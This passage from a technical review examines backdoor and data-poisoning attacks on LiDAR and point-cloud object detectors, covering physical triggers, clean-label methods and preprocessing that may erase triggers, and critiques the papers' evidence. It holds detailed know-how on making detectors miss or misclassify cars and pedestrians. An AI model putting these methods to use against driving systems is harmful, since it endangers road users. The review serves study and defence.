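Here $\rho$ is the share of light that the material scatters, and $A$ and $B$ depend on its roughness. The angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the larger and smaller of the two angles that the incoming and outgoing light make with the perpendicular. The angle between the two directions, measured around the perpendicular, is $\Delta\phi$.

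In a LiDAR the laser and the receiver sit together, so the sensor detects light reflected back along its incoming path, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and $\Delta\phi$ is zero. The returned light also falls with the cosine of the tilt. With *MOBA*'s values for titanium dioxide, a white pigment ($\rho=0.95$, roughness 0.70), the calculated brightness is 0.21 when the surface faces the sensor, 0.21 at a tilt of 30 degrees and 0.19 at 60 degrees. A smooth matte surface would lose half its return at 60 degrees. This near-constant brightness is the best argument for choosing titanium dioxide.

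*MOBA* bases its argument on a score equal to 0.2 times the average mirror-like reflection plus 0.8 times the average diffuse reflection, both at a wavelength of 905 nanometres. The researchers then tested signs made with the different materials.

| Material | Mirror-like | Diffuse | Score | Success of the physical sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 95.9% |
| Aluminium | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 37.3% |
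| Copper | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78.4% |
| White paper | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 46.1% |

The score correctly ranks titanium dioxide first, but only because of the weights. If the weight on mirror-like reflection were slightly above 0.25 instead of 0.2, aluminium would overtake it. The score also doesn't predict the order of the other materials. Aluminium and copper have nearly the same score, yet copper succeeded twice as often. Paper should return about three-quarters as much diffuse light as titanium dioxide, which hardly explains why its success rate was less than half as high. The network may respond to a narrow range of intensities, or the signs may have differed in other ways. These success rates apparently come from MVX-Net, a model that combines camera and LiDAR, because the titanium dioxide figure exactly matches the result for that model.

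### Simulating the sign

The attacker has to give the digital sign an intensity without knowing the angle from which the victim will approach. *MOBA* therefore averages the model over all angles. The term for $\Delta\phi$ averages to $1/\pi$ and the term $\sin\alpha\tan\beta$ to $4/3$, which gives

$$R\approx\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\Big).$$

For titanium dioxide this is about 0.26. The average introduces a modest error for a LiDAR because it includes light leaving in every direction around the perpendicular. As printed, the formula no longer contains an angle or a distance, so it gives every point on the sign the same intensity.

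The second part of the simulation sets the number of points. The digital sign keeps its real size, and the program fills it with a grid of

$$n_y=\max\!\Big(m,\frac{s\,w}{d}\Big)\quad\text{by}\quad n_z=\max\!\Big(m,\frac{s\,h}{d}\Big)$$

points, where $w$ and $h$ are its width and height, $d$ is the distance to the car, $s$ is a constant for the resolution of the sensor, and $m$ is a minimum. Doubling the distance halves both counts and leaves a quarter of the points, as on a real sensor. The minimum departs from this. A far-away digital sign always has some points, while a real one may have none. A single $s$ for both directions also gives the grid equal spacing, whereas the worked example above had readings more than twice as dense horizontally as vertically.

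To train the detectors, the researchers altered 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training frames, or about 557, by adding the digital sign and falsifying the bounding boxes. In the main experiments, they aimed to shrink the box. They then recorded about 500 synchronised camera and LiDAR samples outdoors, with a sensor arrangement modelled on KITTI's, and drew the true boxes by hand. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90% mAP.

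| Detector | Success, full attack | Success without the intensity model | Success without the distance scaling | mAP on cars with the sign, full attack | mAP on cars with the sign, refitted rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% | 9.5% | 71.6–74.6% |
| SECOND | 94.0% | 57.1% | 79.6% | 0.8% | 78.1–86.8% |
| PointPillars | 90.2% | 53.1% | 85.7% | 7.1% | 71.4–75.8% |

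The last column partly makes up for the missing unpoisoned control. The rival attacks' detectors still scored between 71% and 87% on the same kind of recordings with the same physical sign. The sign therefore does little harm by itself, and the drop to below 10% must come mostly from the poisoning. This is better evidence for a working physical backdoor than anything in the roof tests.

The success rate also rose with the share of altered frames, as it did for the roof attack. On VoxelNet it was 70% with 5% of frames altered, 90% with 10% and 93.9% with 15%.

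### Checking the comparison

The abstract of *MOBA*, published in March 2026, claims an average success rate of 93.5% and a lead of more than 41% over earlier attacks. The success rate is an average over the three LiDAR detectors and the fusion model, which had the highest rate. The lead seems to be understated because of a mistake. As the previous section noted, the text presents two rivals' VoxelNet results as averages over all three detectors. Averaging those two figures with the 63.3% of a third rival, BadFusion, gives 52.1%, which is 41.4 points below 93.5%. With the true averages from the results table, the lead would be about 44 points.

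The choice of trigger matters much more. At 20 metres, the exercise ball would return about eight times as many points as the small sign that *MOBA* used to test every competing attack. The roof attack's low scores in that test therefore don't contradict the 96% and 97% that Zhang and colleagues measured with a bag and a ball. The test shows that, for a small flat sign, simulating brightness and density works better than procedures designed for larger or differently shaped triggers.

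On MVX-Net, the physical model of brightness did only slightly better than random values. The researchers compared four ways of assigning intensity in the training data. The attack succeeded 95.9% of the time with the physical model, 91.8% with random values, 81.6% with no intensity and 79.6% with a fixed value of 0.5. Random values are wrong for almost every point, but they may have taught the network to accept a wide range of intensities, which could be just as useful on a real road. The table above shows that intensity matters more for SECOND and PointPillars, but the researchers report no test of random values on those detectors, so it isn't clear whether the physical model is needed there.

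The test set appears to have had 49 objects. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/49, and the results by viewing angle fit 11 successes in 12 from the left, 8 in 9 from directly behind and 27 in 28 from the right, for a total of 46 in 49. If so, the difference between 95.9% for the physical model and 91.8% for random values would be only two objects, 47 against 45. The 93.9% on VoxelNet would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 98% if the 49 objects were independent, and the range would be wider if, as it appears, they involved the same car.

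Those fractions look like the share of cars whose boxes shrank by more than some limit that the paper doesn't give. *MOBA* seems to define success in resizing as an average of shrinkages, but an average would hardly ever fall on exact multiples of 1/49, whereas a share of cars would. The accuracy scores also fit this reading. If the refitted roof attack had shrunk SECOND's boxes by 34% on average, most would have failed KITTI's overlap rule, and mAP could not have stayed at 87%.

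The results by distance are also odd. The full attack succeeded on 100% of close cars, 80% of those at medium range and 100% of far ones. In each of the three versions of the attack, the success rate was the same for close and far cars and lower at medium range. A trigger that loses LiDAR returns with distance should do worst on far cars. Small sample sizes could explain some of this, and the paper doesn't define "far" in metres.

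The most important safety question is whether the sign can make a car disappear. On VoxelNet, the table lists 95.3% for disappearance, which is higher than the 93.9% for resizing even though the paper describes disappearance as harder. The paper also reports that mAP fell by over 95%, so the 95.3% may be the drop in mAP and not the share of missing boxes. On the fusion model, the researchers report these measures separately, with a success rate of 58.3% and a 99.8% loss of mAP. The physical evidence that a small sign can hide a car is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can shrink the car's box.

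*MOBA* bases its claim that the sign would keep working in rain on a calculation, which assumes that a water-repellent coating stays nearly dry and so keeps its reflectance. The researchers recorded in varied conditions but don't break the results down by weather.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Both road studies attacked the detection of cars, and no published test seems to have put a physical backdoor trigger on a pedestrian or a cyclist. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a suitcase on the back seat of a bicycle as a trigger but leave the experiment to future work. Parsons and Li, whose attack causes pedestrians and cyclists to be misclassified as cars, worked entirely in simulation.

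The closest physical test is an evasion attack on a detector without a backdoor. *LiDAttack* (2024) describes placing a printed object next to a real bicycle, scanning the scene and running a detector on the scan. In the indoor experiments, the printed object made the detector misidentify the target, but ordinary objects did not. The attack also worked outdoors.

Results for cars don't predict results for pedestrians well because a pedestrian returns so few points. On the assumptions used above, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would return about 100 points at 20 metres, and the exercise ball about 60. The ball would also hide part of the person carrying it. Even a detector with no backdoor might miss that person, so a test on pedestrians would need the unpoisoned control even more than the tests on cars did. A small sign would hide less of the person, but it would add only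 about seven points at 20 metres and often none at 50 metres.

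## Can a backdoor be planted without altering any label?

The detector attacks described so far relied mainly on false annotations, either deleted or shrunken boxes. A developer who draws or checks every box would catch many of them. A clean-label attack leaves the annotations correct and changes only the points, which makes the backdoor much harder to train into the model.

### Why a correct label teaches so little

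Suppose an attacker adds a ball to some of the toilets in ModelNet40 and leaves the label "toilet" in place, hoping that the network will later call a chair with a ball a toilet. The network can already recognise toilets by their shape, so it has little use for the ball. For a classifier trained with the usual loss $L=-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the labelled class and $z$ is its raw score for that class,

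$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=-(1-p).$$

Once the network gives a toilet a probability $p = 0.95$ of being a toilet, training pushes the toilet score up with a strength of only $1 - p = 0.05$. If the attacker had put the ball on a chair and labelled it "toilet", $p$ would be close to 0 and the push about 20 times as strong. Most of the little that the network still learns from the toilet also comes from its shape rather than the ball.

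While developing PointCBA, the clean-label version of their ball attack, Li and colleagues put the ball on half of ModelNet10's tables and changed nothing else. PointNet++ then classified 23.8% of test objects with the ball as tables. That figure includes real tables, and without them the rate is only about 15%.

A clean-label attacker also has fewer objects to poison. If the trigger can only go on members of the target class, the poisoning rate in a dataset with 40 equally large classes can't exceed 2.5%.

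Researchers have found two ways to plant a backdoor without altering any label. They can make the poisoned object's true features harder to learn from, or make the trigger resemble the target class.

### Turning the object away from its class

PointCBA makes the true features harder to learn. Before adding the ball, the attacker rotates each poisoned object $X_j$ by an angle $\omega_j$ chosen to solve

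$$\max_{\omega_j}\ \sum_{i\neq j} D\big(\phi(X_jA_{\omega_j}),\,\phi(X_i)\big),\qquad \omega_j\le 25^\circ.$$

Here $A_{\omega_j}$ is the rotation, $\phi$ extracts the features of a clean surrogate network, $D$ is a distance, and the sum runs over the other objects in the class. A person can still recognize the rotated table, but its features lie far from those of other tables. The network gives it a lower probability of being a table, so training makes larger updates to fit it, and the ball is the one feature that the rotated tables share. Li and colleagues call this feature disentanglement. At test time the attacker adds only the ball, so the rotation is not part of the trigger.

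| Treatment of the poisoned objects | Feature distance, ModelNet10 | Success, ModelNet10 | Feature distance, ShapeNetPart | Success, ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball only | 0.66 | 23.8% | 0.80 | 19.0% |
| Ball and random rotation | 1.17 | 40.2% | 1.05 | 41.0% |
| Ball and optimised rotation | 1.40 | 53.8% | 1.21 | 48.6% |

These results are for PointNet++. A random rotation brings more than half of the improvement, so the search is useful but not essential.

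On ModelNet40, PointCBA succeeded on 56.8% of inputs for PointNet, 66.0% for PointNet++, 50.9% for DGCNN and 61.2% for PointCNN. The version with false labels reached at least 97% on all four. Randomly shifting the ball hardly affected the version with false labels but cut PointCBA's success to as little as 19.9%, which would be a serious handicap for anyone placing a real object by hand.

Success also depended on the target class. On ModelNet10, it ranged from 23.1% for bathtubs, which make up 2.7% of the data, to 64.5% for chairs, which make up 22.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the variation to the number of objects available to poison. That can't fully explain it, since nightstands, desks and dressers each make up 5.0% of the data but had success rates of 59.6%, 48.7% and 43.5%.

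In the published procedure, the attacker trains the surrogate on the victim's whole clean dataset with the victim's architecture. The architecture matters less than the data. Poisoned objects made with PointNet++ also planted the backdoor in PointNet (68.1%), PointCNN (60.6%) and DGCNN (38.3%).

### Changing the object's fine detail

Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*, instead put features of the target class into the object. Their generator, MorphNet, takes an object and a target class and returns a slightly deformed copy. They train it to minimise

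$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda L_{\text{rec}},$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is small when a clean PointNet assigns the copy to the target class, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the Chamfer distance between copy and original. The generator keeps the overall shape and hides its changes in the fine detail.

The attacker poisons 30% of the objects in each class by morphing each one toward its own class. A chair gets extra detail that PointNet associates with chairs, and its label remains "chair". At test time, the attacker adds the same kind of detail to a lamp so that PointNet classifies it as a chair. The generator that morphs the objects takes the class as an input, so one round of poisoning lets the attacker target any class.

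Averaged over all target classes, MorphNet's attack succeeded 82.4% of the time against PointNet on ModelNet40 and 76.7% on ShapeNetCore, which has 55 classes. On five of the ModelNet40 classes, it succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% and 18.3% for two clean-label attacks adapted from images and video. Clean accuracy barely changed. However, the attacker has to alter nearly 3,000 training objects, and a standard noise filter reduced the 82.4% success rate to 5.6%, as the next section discusses.

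MorphNet's training also makes the result hard to interpret. The generator learns to fool a clean PointNet, and the victim is another PointNet, so morphed lamps might fool the victim even without poisoning. The main results include no test of morphed objects on an unpoisoned network. Tian and colleagues find that success rises with the poisoning rate, so the poisoning has some effect. The lower success rates on PointNet++ (49.9%) and DGCNN (42.4%) could reflect either a weaker backdoor or an evasion attack that transfers poorly.

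### A trigger that means "not this class"

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PointNCBW*, turned the idea around. Their poisoned objects come from every class except the target, so the size of the target class no longer limits the attack. Suppose the target is "keyboard". The procedure takes a chair $x_s$ and looks for a change $q$ that brings its features close to those of keyboards:

$$\min_{q}\ \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x_t\in D_t}\big\lVert g(q(x_s))-g(x_t)\big\rVert,$$

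with $D_t$ a sample of keyboards and $g$ the surrogate's features. The change is a rotation followed by small shifts of individual points. The procedure then adds a small ball of 50 points and keeps the label "chair".

The network is trained on an object that it would mistake for a keyboard, but that has a ball and is correctly labeled as something else. It learns to treat the ball as evidence against "keyboard", so it later misclassifies a real keyboard that has the ball.

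With 1% of ModelNet40's training objects altered, PointNCBW's trigger made PointNet misclassify 82.1% of keyboards and PointNet++ misclassify 85.6%. PointCBA's success rates at the same 1% were 31.3% and 50.9%. These rates are not directly comparable, because PointCBA has to produce one particular class, whereas any wrong answer counts for PointNCBW. PointCBA also did worse with more classes, falling below 40% once a subset of ModelNet40 had more than 30, while PointNCBW stayed above 80%.

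The researchers also put the ball on correctly labelled objects from other classes without changing the objects' features. The attack success rate was 0.0% on all four networks they tested. On PointNet, shifting points alone raised the rate to 18.4%, rotation alone to 78.8%, and both together to 82.1%. Rotation accounts for nearly all of the gain, and Wei and colleagues expect the method to weaken if future networks become less sensitive to it.

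Their purpose was to protect datasets. An owner plants the backdoor before publishing, and if a company later sells a model, the owner can query it to find out whether it was trained on the data. For each of $m$ keyboards, the owner compares the probability of "keyboard" without the ball, $P_b$, and with it, $P_v$. The owner concludes that the company used the dataset only if a paired t-test shows that $P_b$ exceeds $P_v$ by more than a margin $\tau$. Wei and colleagues prove that the test succeeds if the share $W$ of keyboards that the ball makes the model misclassify satisfies

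$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W+\zeta-\tau-1)>t_\alpha\sqrt{W-W^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is a lower limit on $P_b$ and $t_\alpha$ is the critical value of the t-test. With 100 keyboards, $\zeta=0.9$, $\tau=0.2$ and a 5% significance level, a $W$ of about 38% is enough. An owner therefore needs a much less reliable backdoor than an attacker does.

The ownership test required an unpoisoned control, which the attack papers usually lack. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, the ball lowered the keyboard probability by 0.87 on average in a model trained on the marked data and by only 0.02 in one trained on clean data. The test needs the margin $\tau$ because of that 0.02 drop. With $\tau=0$, it wrongly identified the clean model as trained on the marked data, with a p-value of $10^{-11}$.

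Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to detectors, using fake vehicles to train the network to associate the trigger with "not a car". Parsons and Li class the whole attack as dirty-label, which is right for the version that deletes boxes but debatable for the one with fake vehicles. Arguably, then, a way to make detectors miss cars without using a false label already existed in 2022.

### A ball that looks like a car to a detector

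In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li tried to cause the opposite error, making a detector report a pedestrian or cyclist as a car. As in MorphNet, their trigger has features of the target class, but they built it from new points instead of deforming the object.

Their surrogate is a 3DSSD detector, trained on nuScenes and then adjusted on KITTI cars until it recognises only that class. The trigger $\delta$ starts as 250 random points filling a ball with a radius of one metre. The attacker adds it to scenes $x$ and moves its points to solve

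$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{cls}}+L_{\text{loc}}+L_{\text{den}}\big].$$

The three terms depend on the surrogate's output near the ball. $L_{\text{cls}}$ rewards high confidence in a car there, $L_{\text{loc}}$ rewards a box centred on the ball, and $L_{\text{den}}$ rewards several candidate boxes close by. The objective has no term for the dimensions or outline of a car. The search makes 24 passes over 600 KITTI frames and leaves each point's intensity at its random starting value.

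Parsons and Li then copied each point four times with tiny offsets, so that the trigger would survive the thinning that detectors apply to dense clouds. They put the resulting 1,000 points on one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training frames and left all the boxes unchanged. They attacked a published PointPillars model, already trained on KITTI, by training it further on the poisoned set.

For the test, they put the ball on a pedestrian in 100 validation frames and on a cyclist in another 100. They count a misclassification when the detector no longer finds the pedestrian or cyclist but reports a car within 3 metres of the ball. If it finds neither the original object nor a car within that distance, they count a disappearance. Total disruption is the sum of the two.

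Parsons and Li compared the optimised trigger with a random ball of the same size and number of points. They poisoned a separate copy of the detector with the ball in the same way. They also attacked SECOND, the voxel detector.

| Detector and trigger | Pedestrians reported as cars | Cyclists reported as cars | Mean misclassified | Mean disappeared | Total disruption | Change in clean mAP (points) |
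|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random ball | 29% | 55% | 42% | 58% | 100% | −7.7 |
| PointPillars, optimised ball | 63% | 83% | 73% | 26% | 99% | −6.1 |
| SECOND, random ball | 47% | 66% | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84% | −6.0 |
| SECOND, optimised ball | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 27% | 74.5% | −5.3 |

On PointPillars, optimising the ball raised the misclassification rate by 31 percentage points but did not increase total disruption, because almost all of the gain came from people the detector would otherwise have missed. Parsons and Li treat a chosen wrong class as the stronger attack, and it does show more control. But it may be less dangerous for the person in the road, because a system that reports a car has still detected something there.

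The two detectors can't be compared directly because the SECOND attack poisoned 10% of the frames (326) and used a larger ball of 1,500 points. Its rules for success were also looser, accepting a car up to 5 metres from the ball. Even so, the random ball did better.

The figures in the table count every box with a confidence of at least 0.1. When Parsons and Li raised the threshold to 0.5 on SECOND, the random ball's rate fell from 56.5% to 8% and the optimised ball's from 47.5% to 25.5%. Most of the random ball's false cars were low-confidence detections, and optimisation raised the confidence of some. With the optimised ball, a driving system that ignores detections below 0.5 would therefore report a false car about a quarter of the time on SECOND. The 73% on PointPillars would presumably also fall, since Parsons and Li note that a higher threshold turns misclassifications into disappearances.

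### How much did the 16 frames do?

Parsons and Li report no unpoisoned control for either ball. This omission matters more here than in the roof attack because the optimised ball is designed as an evasion attack. The attacker shapes it until an unpoisoned 3DSSD detects a car, and a clean PointPillars might detect one too.

Parsons and Li's parameter sweeps give some indirect evidence of the poisoning's effect. They tested 360 combinations of poisoning rate (0.1% to 15%), radius (0.1 to 2 metres) and point density. Misclassification rose with the poisoning rate, levelled off at a rate of around 5% to 10%, and peaked at 83%. As with the roof attack, that rise must come from the poisoned frames. Total disruption exceeded 80% in most combinations and changed much less with the poisoning rate. The ball alone is probably enough to hide the person, in which case the poisoning mainly affects whether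 the detector reports a car instead.

Misclassification was low for every radius up to 0.9 metres and jumped at 1.0 metres, the value used in the main result. Parsons and Li do not explain the jump. Some of it may be chance, because the main results come from a single training run for each trigger.

Another of their experiments suggests how much results could vary between runs. To compare shapes, they poisoned 2% of the frames and found a misclassification rate of 61% for what appears to be the same ball, 12 points lower than the 73% they obtained with a quarter as many poisoned frames. If more poison doesn't make the attack weaker, the gap comes from random variation in training, and a repeat of the main experiment could easily differ by ten points. The 31-point advantage over the random ball is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

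In the same experiment, a trigger with the proportions of a car did much worse than the ball, at 26%, even though its optimisation had extra terms that rewarded a car-like shape. Its false cars typically appeared 7.7 metres away from the trigger. Parsons and Li suggest that a ball works better because it looks the same from every direction and its points are packed more tightly.

The loss of clean accuracy probably has little to do with the backdoor, since it stayed between roughly 5 and 9 points whether the attacker had altered 3 frames or nearly 500. The poisoned PointPillars scored 57.5% mAP, 6.1 points below the published model, and the random ball's detector lost even more. But the published model had not gone through the additional training, so neither figure separates the effect of the poison from that of the extra training. Training a third copy further on clean frames would have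 done so. An attacker would still have a problem if the victim noticed the drop.

### Could a real object have produced those points?

The experiment doesn't quite match the roadside attacker that Parsons and Li have in mind. The trigger was optimised on 600 frames that included the 16 it later poisoned. Someone at the roadside doesn't have the victim's recordings and would have to optimise the trigger on similar ones.

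The ball's position is a bigger obstacle, because the procedure appears to centre it on the car and rest it on the ground. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, about five-sixths of a ball with a one-metre radius would then be inside the car's box, and most of that part would be inside the bodywork, where laser pulses can't reach. A real object would have to sit on or beside the car, so its points would be in different places from those used to train the detector.

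The trigger also has the same number of points at every distance. Under the earlier assumptions about KITTI's sensor, a solid ball of this size would return 1,000 points at about 12 metres, 380 at 20 metres and 170 at 30. The ball's points would all lie on the side facing the sensor, while the trigger's points fill the whole volume.

Parsons and Li propose a cluster of small chrome reflectors on thin struts coated in a material that absorbs infrared light. Such a cluster could return points from its interior. But the device they draw, mounted on the rear rack of a bicycle, is only 40 centimetres across and has 30 reflectors. They label it a disappearance trigger, and in their sweep, balls that small seldom caused a cyclist to be detected as a car. The trigger that produced the 73% result is two metres wide. They suggest that a pedestrian could carry the device as a backpack, but a person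 could hardly wear one that wide.

### A backdoor passed between vehicles

An attacker could also try to leave the labels unchanged and alter what the network computes from the points. In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles share information so that each can detect objects its own sensors miss. *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improves on a single vehicle's perception but also exposes the vehicle to harmful messages from a malicious neighbour.

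The vehicles usually exchange their networks' internal features, because raw point clouds take too much bandwidth. This works well if all the vehicles run the same network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception*, point out that features from a different network can reduce performance dramatically. The receiving system then needs domain adaptation, which is further training that lets it use the other vehicles' features.

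BadMDA, an attack that Chen, Du and colleagues published in 2025, targets this additional training. According to Parsons and Li, a malicious vehicle sends specially crafted feature maps during the adaptation, and the victim learns to overlook objects. The attacker does not change any annotations but needs access to the victim's architecture and internal representations, which Parsons and Li consider unrealistic for mainstream driving systems.

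A malicious neighbouring vehicle can already do damage while driving by sending false features when it wants an object to vanish. A backdoor would be worth the extra work mainly if it stayed in the victim's network after that vehicle had gone.

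## Do voxelization, downsampling and outlier removal erase the trigger?

Before a point cloud reaches the network, software usually thins it, sorts it into cells or deletes stray returns, and training code adds random rotations, scalings and noise. Developers take these steps for speed and accuracy, but any of them could also remove a trigger or make it look like ordinary variation. In tests on single objects, whether the trigger still works depends mostly on the combination of operation and trigger type. Far fewer tests cover whole driving scenes.

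### What each operation does

Random sampling keeps a fixed number of points. Every point is equally likely to be kept, so a trigger loses about the same share of its points as the object does.

Farthest-point sampling, the method by which IRBA picks its anchors, adds one point at a time:

$$p_{j+1}=\arg\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{i\le j}\lVert x-p_i\rVert .$$

Random sampling and farthest-point sampling affect a clustered trigger differently. For example, an object might have 1,000 points in a cube of side 1, with a 32-point trigger ball of radius 0.05 floating 0.4 away from it. If 128 points are kept, random sampling keeps four of the ball's points on average and loses the whole ball about 1% of the time. Farthest-point sampling always keeps at least one of the ball's points because the ball is far from everything else, but it probably keeps only one or two because the ball's points are so close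 together.

Voxel-grid averaging divides space into cells and replaces the points in each occupied cell with their average. Detectors usually sort points into cells without averaging them, and limit how many points a cell may hold. VoxelNet, for example, keeps a random 35 points from any cell that has more.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) computes the mean distance from each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and then deletes the points for which that distance is unusually large:

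$$d_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j\in N_k(x_i)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,\qquad \text{delete } x_i \text{ if } d_i>\mu+\alpha\sigma .$$

Here $N_k(x_i)$ is the set of neighbours, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d_i$ over the whole cloud, and $\alpha$ sets the strictness. Gao and colleagues instead delete the 100 points with the largest $d_i$, whatever their values. The version Xiang and colleagues tested deletes points that are unusually close together as well as those that are unusually far apart.

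### The same cluster, filtered and merged

Suppose the filter uses $k=30$ and $\alpha=2$, and the points on the object have an average $d_i$ of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02. These numbers are invented but plausible for a cube of side 1.

The ball has 32 points, so each point's 30 nearest neighbours all belong to the ball. Two random points on a sphere of radius 0.05 are on average 0.067 apart, which puts $d_i$ at about 0.065. This is below the threshold of 0.12, so the filter does not remove the ball.

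A ball of ten points gives each of them only nine companions. The other 21 neighbours have to come from the object, at least 0.4 away:

$$d_i\approx\frac{9\times0.067+21\times0.4}{30}\approx0.30 .$$

The ball's own points raise the threshold slightly, to 0.14, but the filter still deletes all ten.

| Points in the ball | Neighbours counted ($k$) | $d_i$ of a ball point | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
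| 32 | 30 | 0.065 | 0.12 | ball stays |
| 10 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.14 | ball goes |
| 32 | 60 | 0.23 | 0.18 | ball goes |

The last row uses the larger object distances that result from $k=60$. A cluster is removed when too many of its points' $k$ nearest neighbours lie on the object. With $k=30$, a cluster in this example needs about 26 points to survive.

Voxel downsampling with 0.2-wide cells, twice the width of the ball, replaces the points in each cell of the same cloud with their average. A randomly placed 32-point ball lies entirely inside one cell about one time in eight, and it then becomes a single point near its own centre. Otherwise the grid cuts it into at most eight pieces, and each piece becomes a point.

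Merging the ball's points does not necessarily remove the backdoor, since Li and colleagues triggered one with a single added point. Merging would also sharply reduce the object's resolution, from 1,000 points to about 55, because an object with the spacing assumed above has a surface area of about 1.5 and would occupy roughly 55 of these cells.

### What the attack papers measured

The table gives attack success rates in percent, with rows marked "none" as baselines. Feng et al. applied each operation separately, SOR at test time and the others during training. Gao et al. and Ning et al. added operations one after another during training, so a plus sign means "in addition to the row above". "Bending" is IRBA's local deformation.

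| Study | Operation and setting | Added ball | 10° rotation | Bending | Intensity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, PointNet++, ModelNet40 | none | 98.9 | 96.7 | 98.3 | – |
| | SOR, $k=60$, $\alpha=0.5$ | 46.5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | – |
| | rotation up to 10°, vertical axis | 99.0 | 7.7 | 97.7 | – |
| | rotation up to 10°, all axes | 99.1 | 30.5 | 92.8 | – |
| | scaling by 0.5 to 1.5 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 | – |
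| | random loss of up to 20% of points | 99.4 | 96.1 | 94.9 | – |
| | jitter (random noise of about 0.02 per point) | 98.7 | 95.1 | 90.0 | – |
| Gao and colleagues, PointNet++, ModelNet10 | none | 100 | 98.3 | 98.1 | – |
| | random sampling only | 100 | 97.3 | 96.7 | – |
| | SOR only, $k=30$, 100 points deleted | 17.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | – |
| | + rotation up to 20°, vertical axis | 11.7 | 8.4 | 96.6 | – |
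| | + full 3D rotation, scaling, shift, point loss, jitter | 9.3 | 9.1 | 47.5 | – |
| Ning and colleagues, PointNet, KITTI objects | none | 99.9 | 62.8 | 74.3 | 98.7 |
| | SOR, $k=30$, $\alpha=2$ | 0.03 | 61.7 | 70.8 | 99.2 |
| | + rotation up to 20°, one axis | 0.4 | 1.0 | 70.7 | 99.5 |
| | + full 3D rotation, scaling, shift, point loss, jitter | 4.5 | 1.5 | 21.6 | 99.6 |

### Why results for added clusters disagree

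The two papers that introduced added-cluster triggers reported that the triggers survived SOR. Li and colleagues found that SOR had almost no effect on their ball trigger with the settings of DUP-Net, a defence that filters the cloud and then uses a network to add points back. The success rate fell by about 8% only when $k$ reached 20. Later papers, however, mostly treat added clusters as a solved problem. Shan and colleagues count SOR among the most effective defences that clean the data before training, particularly against added points.

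The number of neighbours the filter checks for each point, $k$, probably explains most of the conflict. Xiang and colleagues give DUP-Net's setting as $k=2$, so each point in a cluster of three or more can have both neighbours inside the cluster. Li and colleagues' ball had up to 51 points. Gao and colleagues used a ball of about ten points with a $k$ of 30, and Feng and colleagues used about 31 points with a $k$ of 60, so the filter had to include points outside the ball. About half of the attacks in Feng and colleagues' test still worked, possibly because the ball was close enough to some objects for their points to serve as near neighbours.

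Filtering the training data can keep a network from learning the backdoor, whereas a filter used only at test time has to remove the trigger from every input to a network that already has it. But deleting the ball from a training object does not correct its false label. In Gao and colleagues' test, SOR in training lowered the clean accuracy of the network poisoned with the ball from 93.2% to 84.4%. With the rotation and bending triggers, which SOR leaves in place, accuracy fell by one point or less. The filter itself therefore did little harm to accuracy, and most of the loss with the ball probably came from training objects that now looked ordinary but were still labeled "table". A developer who saw such a drop after filtering would have a reason to check the labels.

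### When augmentation reproduces the trigger

Random rotation during training disables the rotation trigger because it can turn clean objects to the same angles as poisoned ones. If training rotates every object by a random angle $\omega$, a clean chair ends up at $\omega$ and a poisoned one at $\omega+10^\circ$. If the two ranges overlap, the network trains on many correctly labelled chairs at the angles meant to trigger the label "toilet".

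The range of rotation therefore has to be wide enough. When Gao and colleagues rotated training objects by 0 to 10 degrees, the trigger still worked 97.5% of the time. It worked 11.7% of the time with a range of 0 to 20 degrees, and 3.4% with a full circle. Feng and colleagues also used a maximum of 10 degrees, but their trigger worked only 7.7% of the time. A likely reason is the direction of the turns. If Gao and colleagues turned objects one way only, the clean ones lay between 0 and 10 degrees and the poisoned ones between 10 and 20, so the network could still separate them. Turning objects both ways would put clean ones between −10 and 10 degrees and poisoned ones between 0 and 20, so the two ranges would overlap.

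The rotation axis used in training also has to match the trigger's. Li and colleagues found that rotation in training stopped their rotation trigger only when it was about the vertical axis. Rotation reduced the success of their ball and clean-label attacks by less than 10%, and jitter and scaling reduced it by at most 5%.

Bending is harder to reproduce because it depends on many numbers instead of one angle. Gao and colleagues tested a defender who bends training objects with the same method but doesn't know the attacker's settings. The attack still succeeded between 55% and 91% of the time. Combining many ordinary augmentations weakened it more, to 47.5%. In Ning and colleagues' test on KITTI objects, the full set of augmentations reduced its success rate to 21.6%. The same set reduced the autoencoder trigger's success rate from 86.1% to 3.8%, mostly at the step that added full 3D rotation.

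That step lowered clean accuracy on KITTI by about five to eight points, depending on the attack. It also makes little sense for driving, because it would train the network on upside-down cars.

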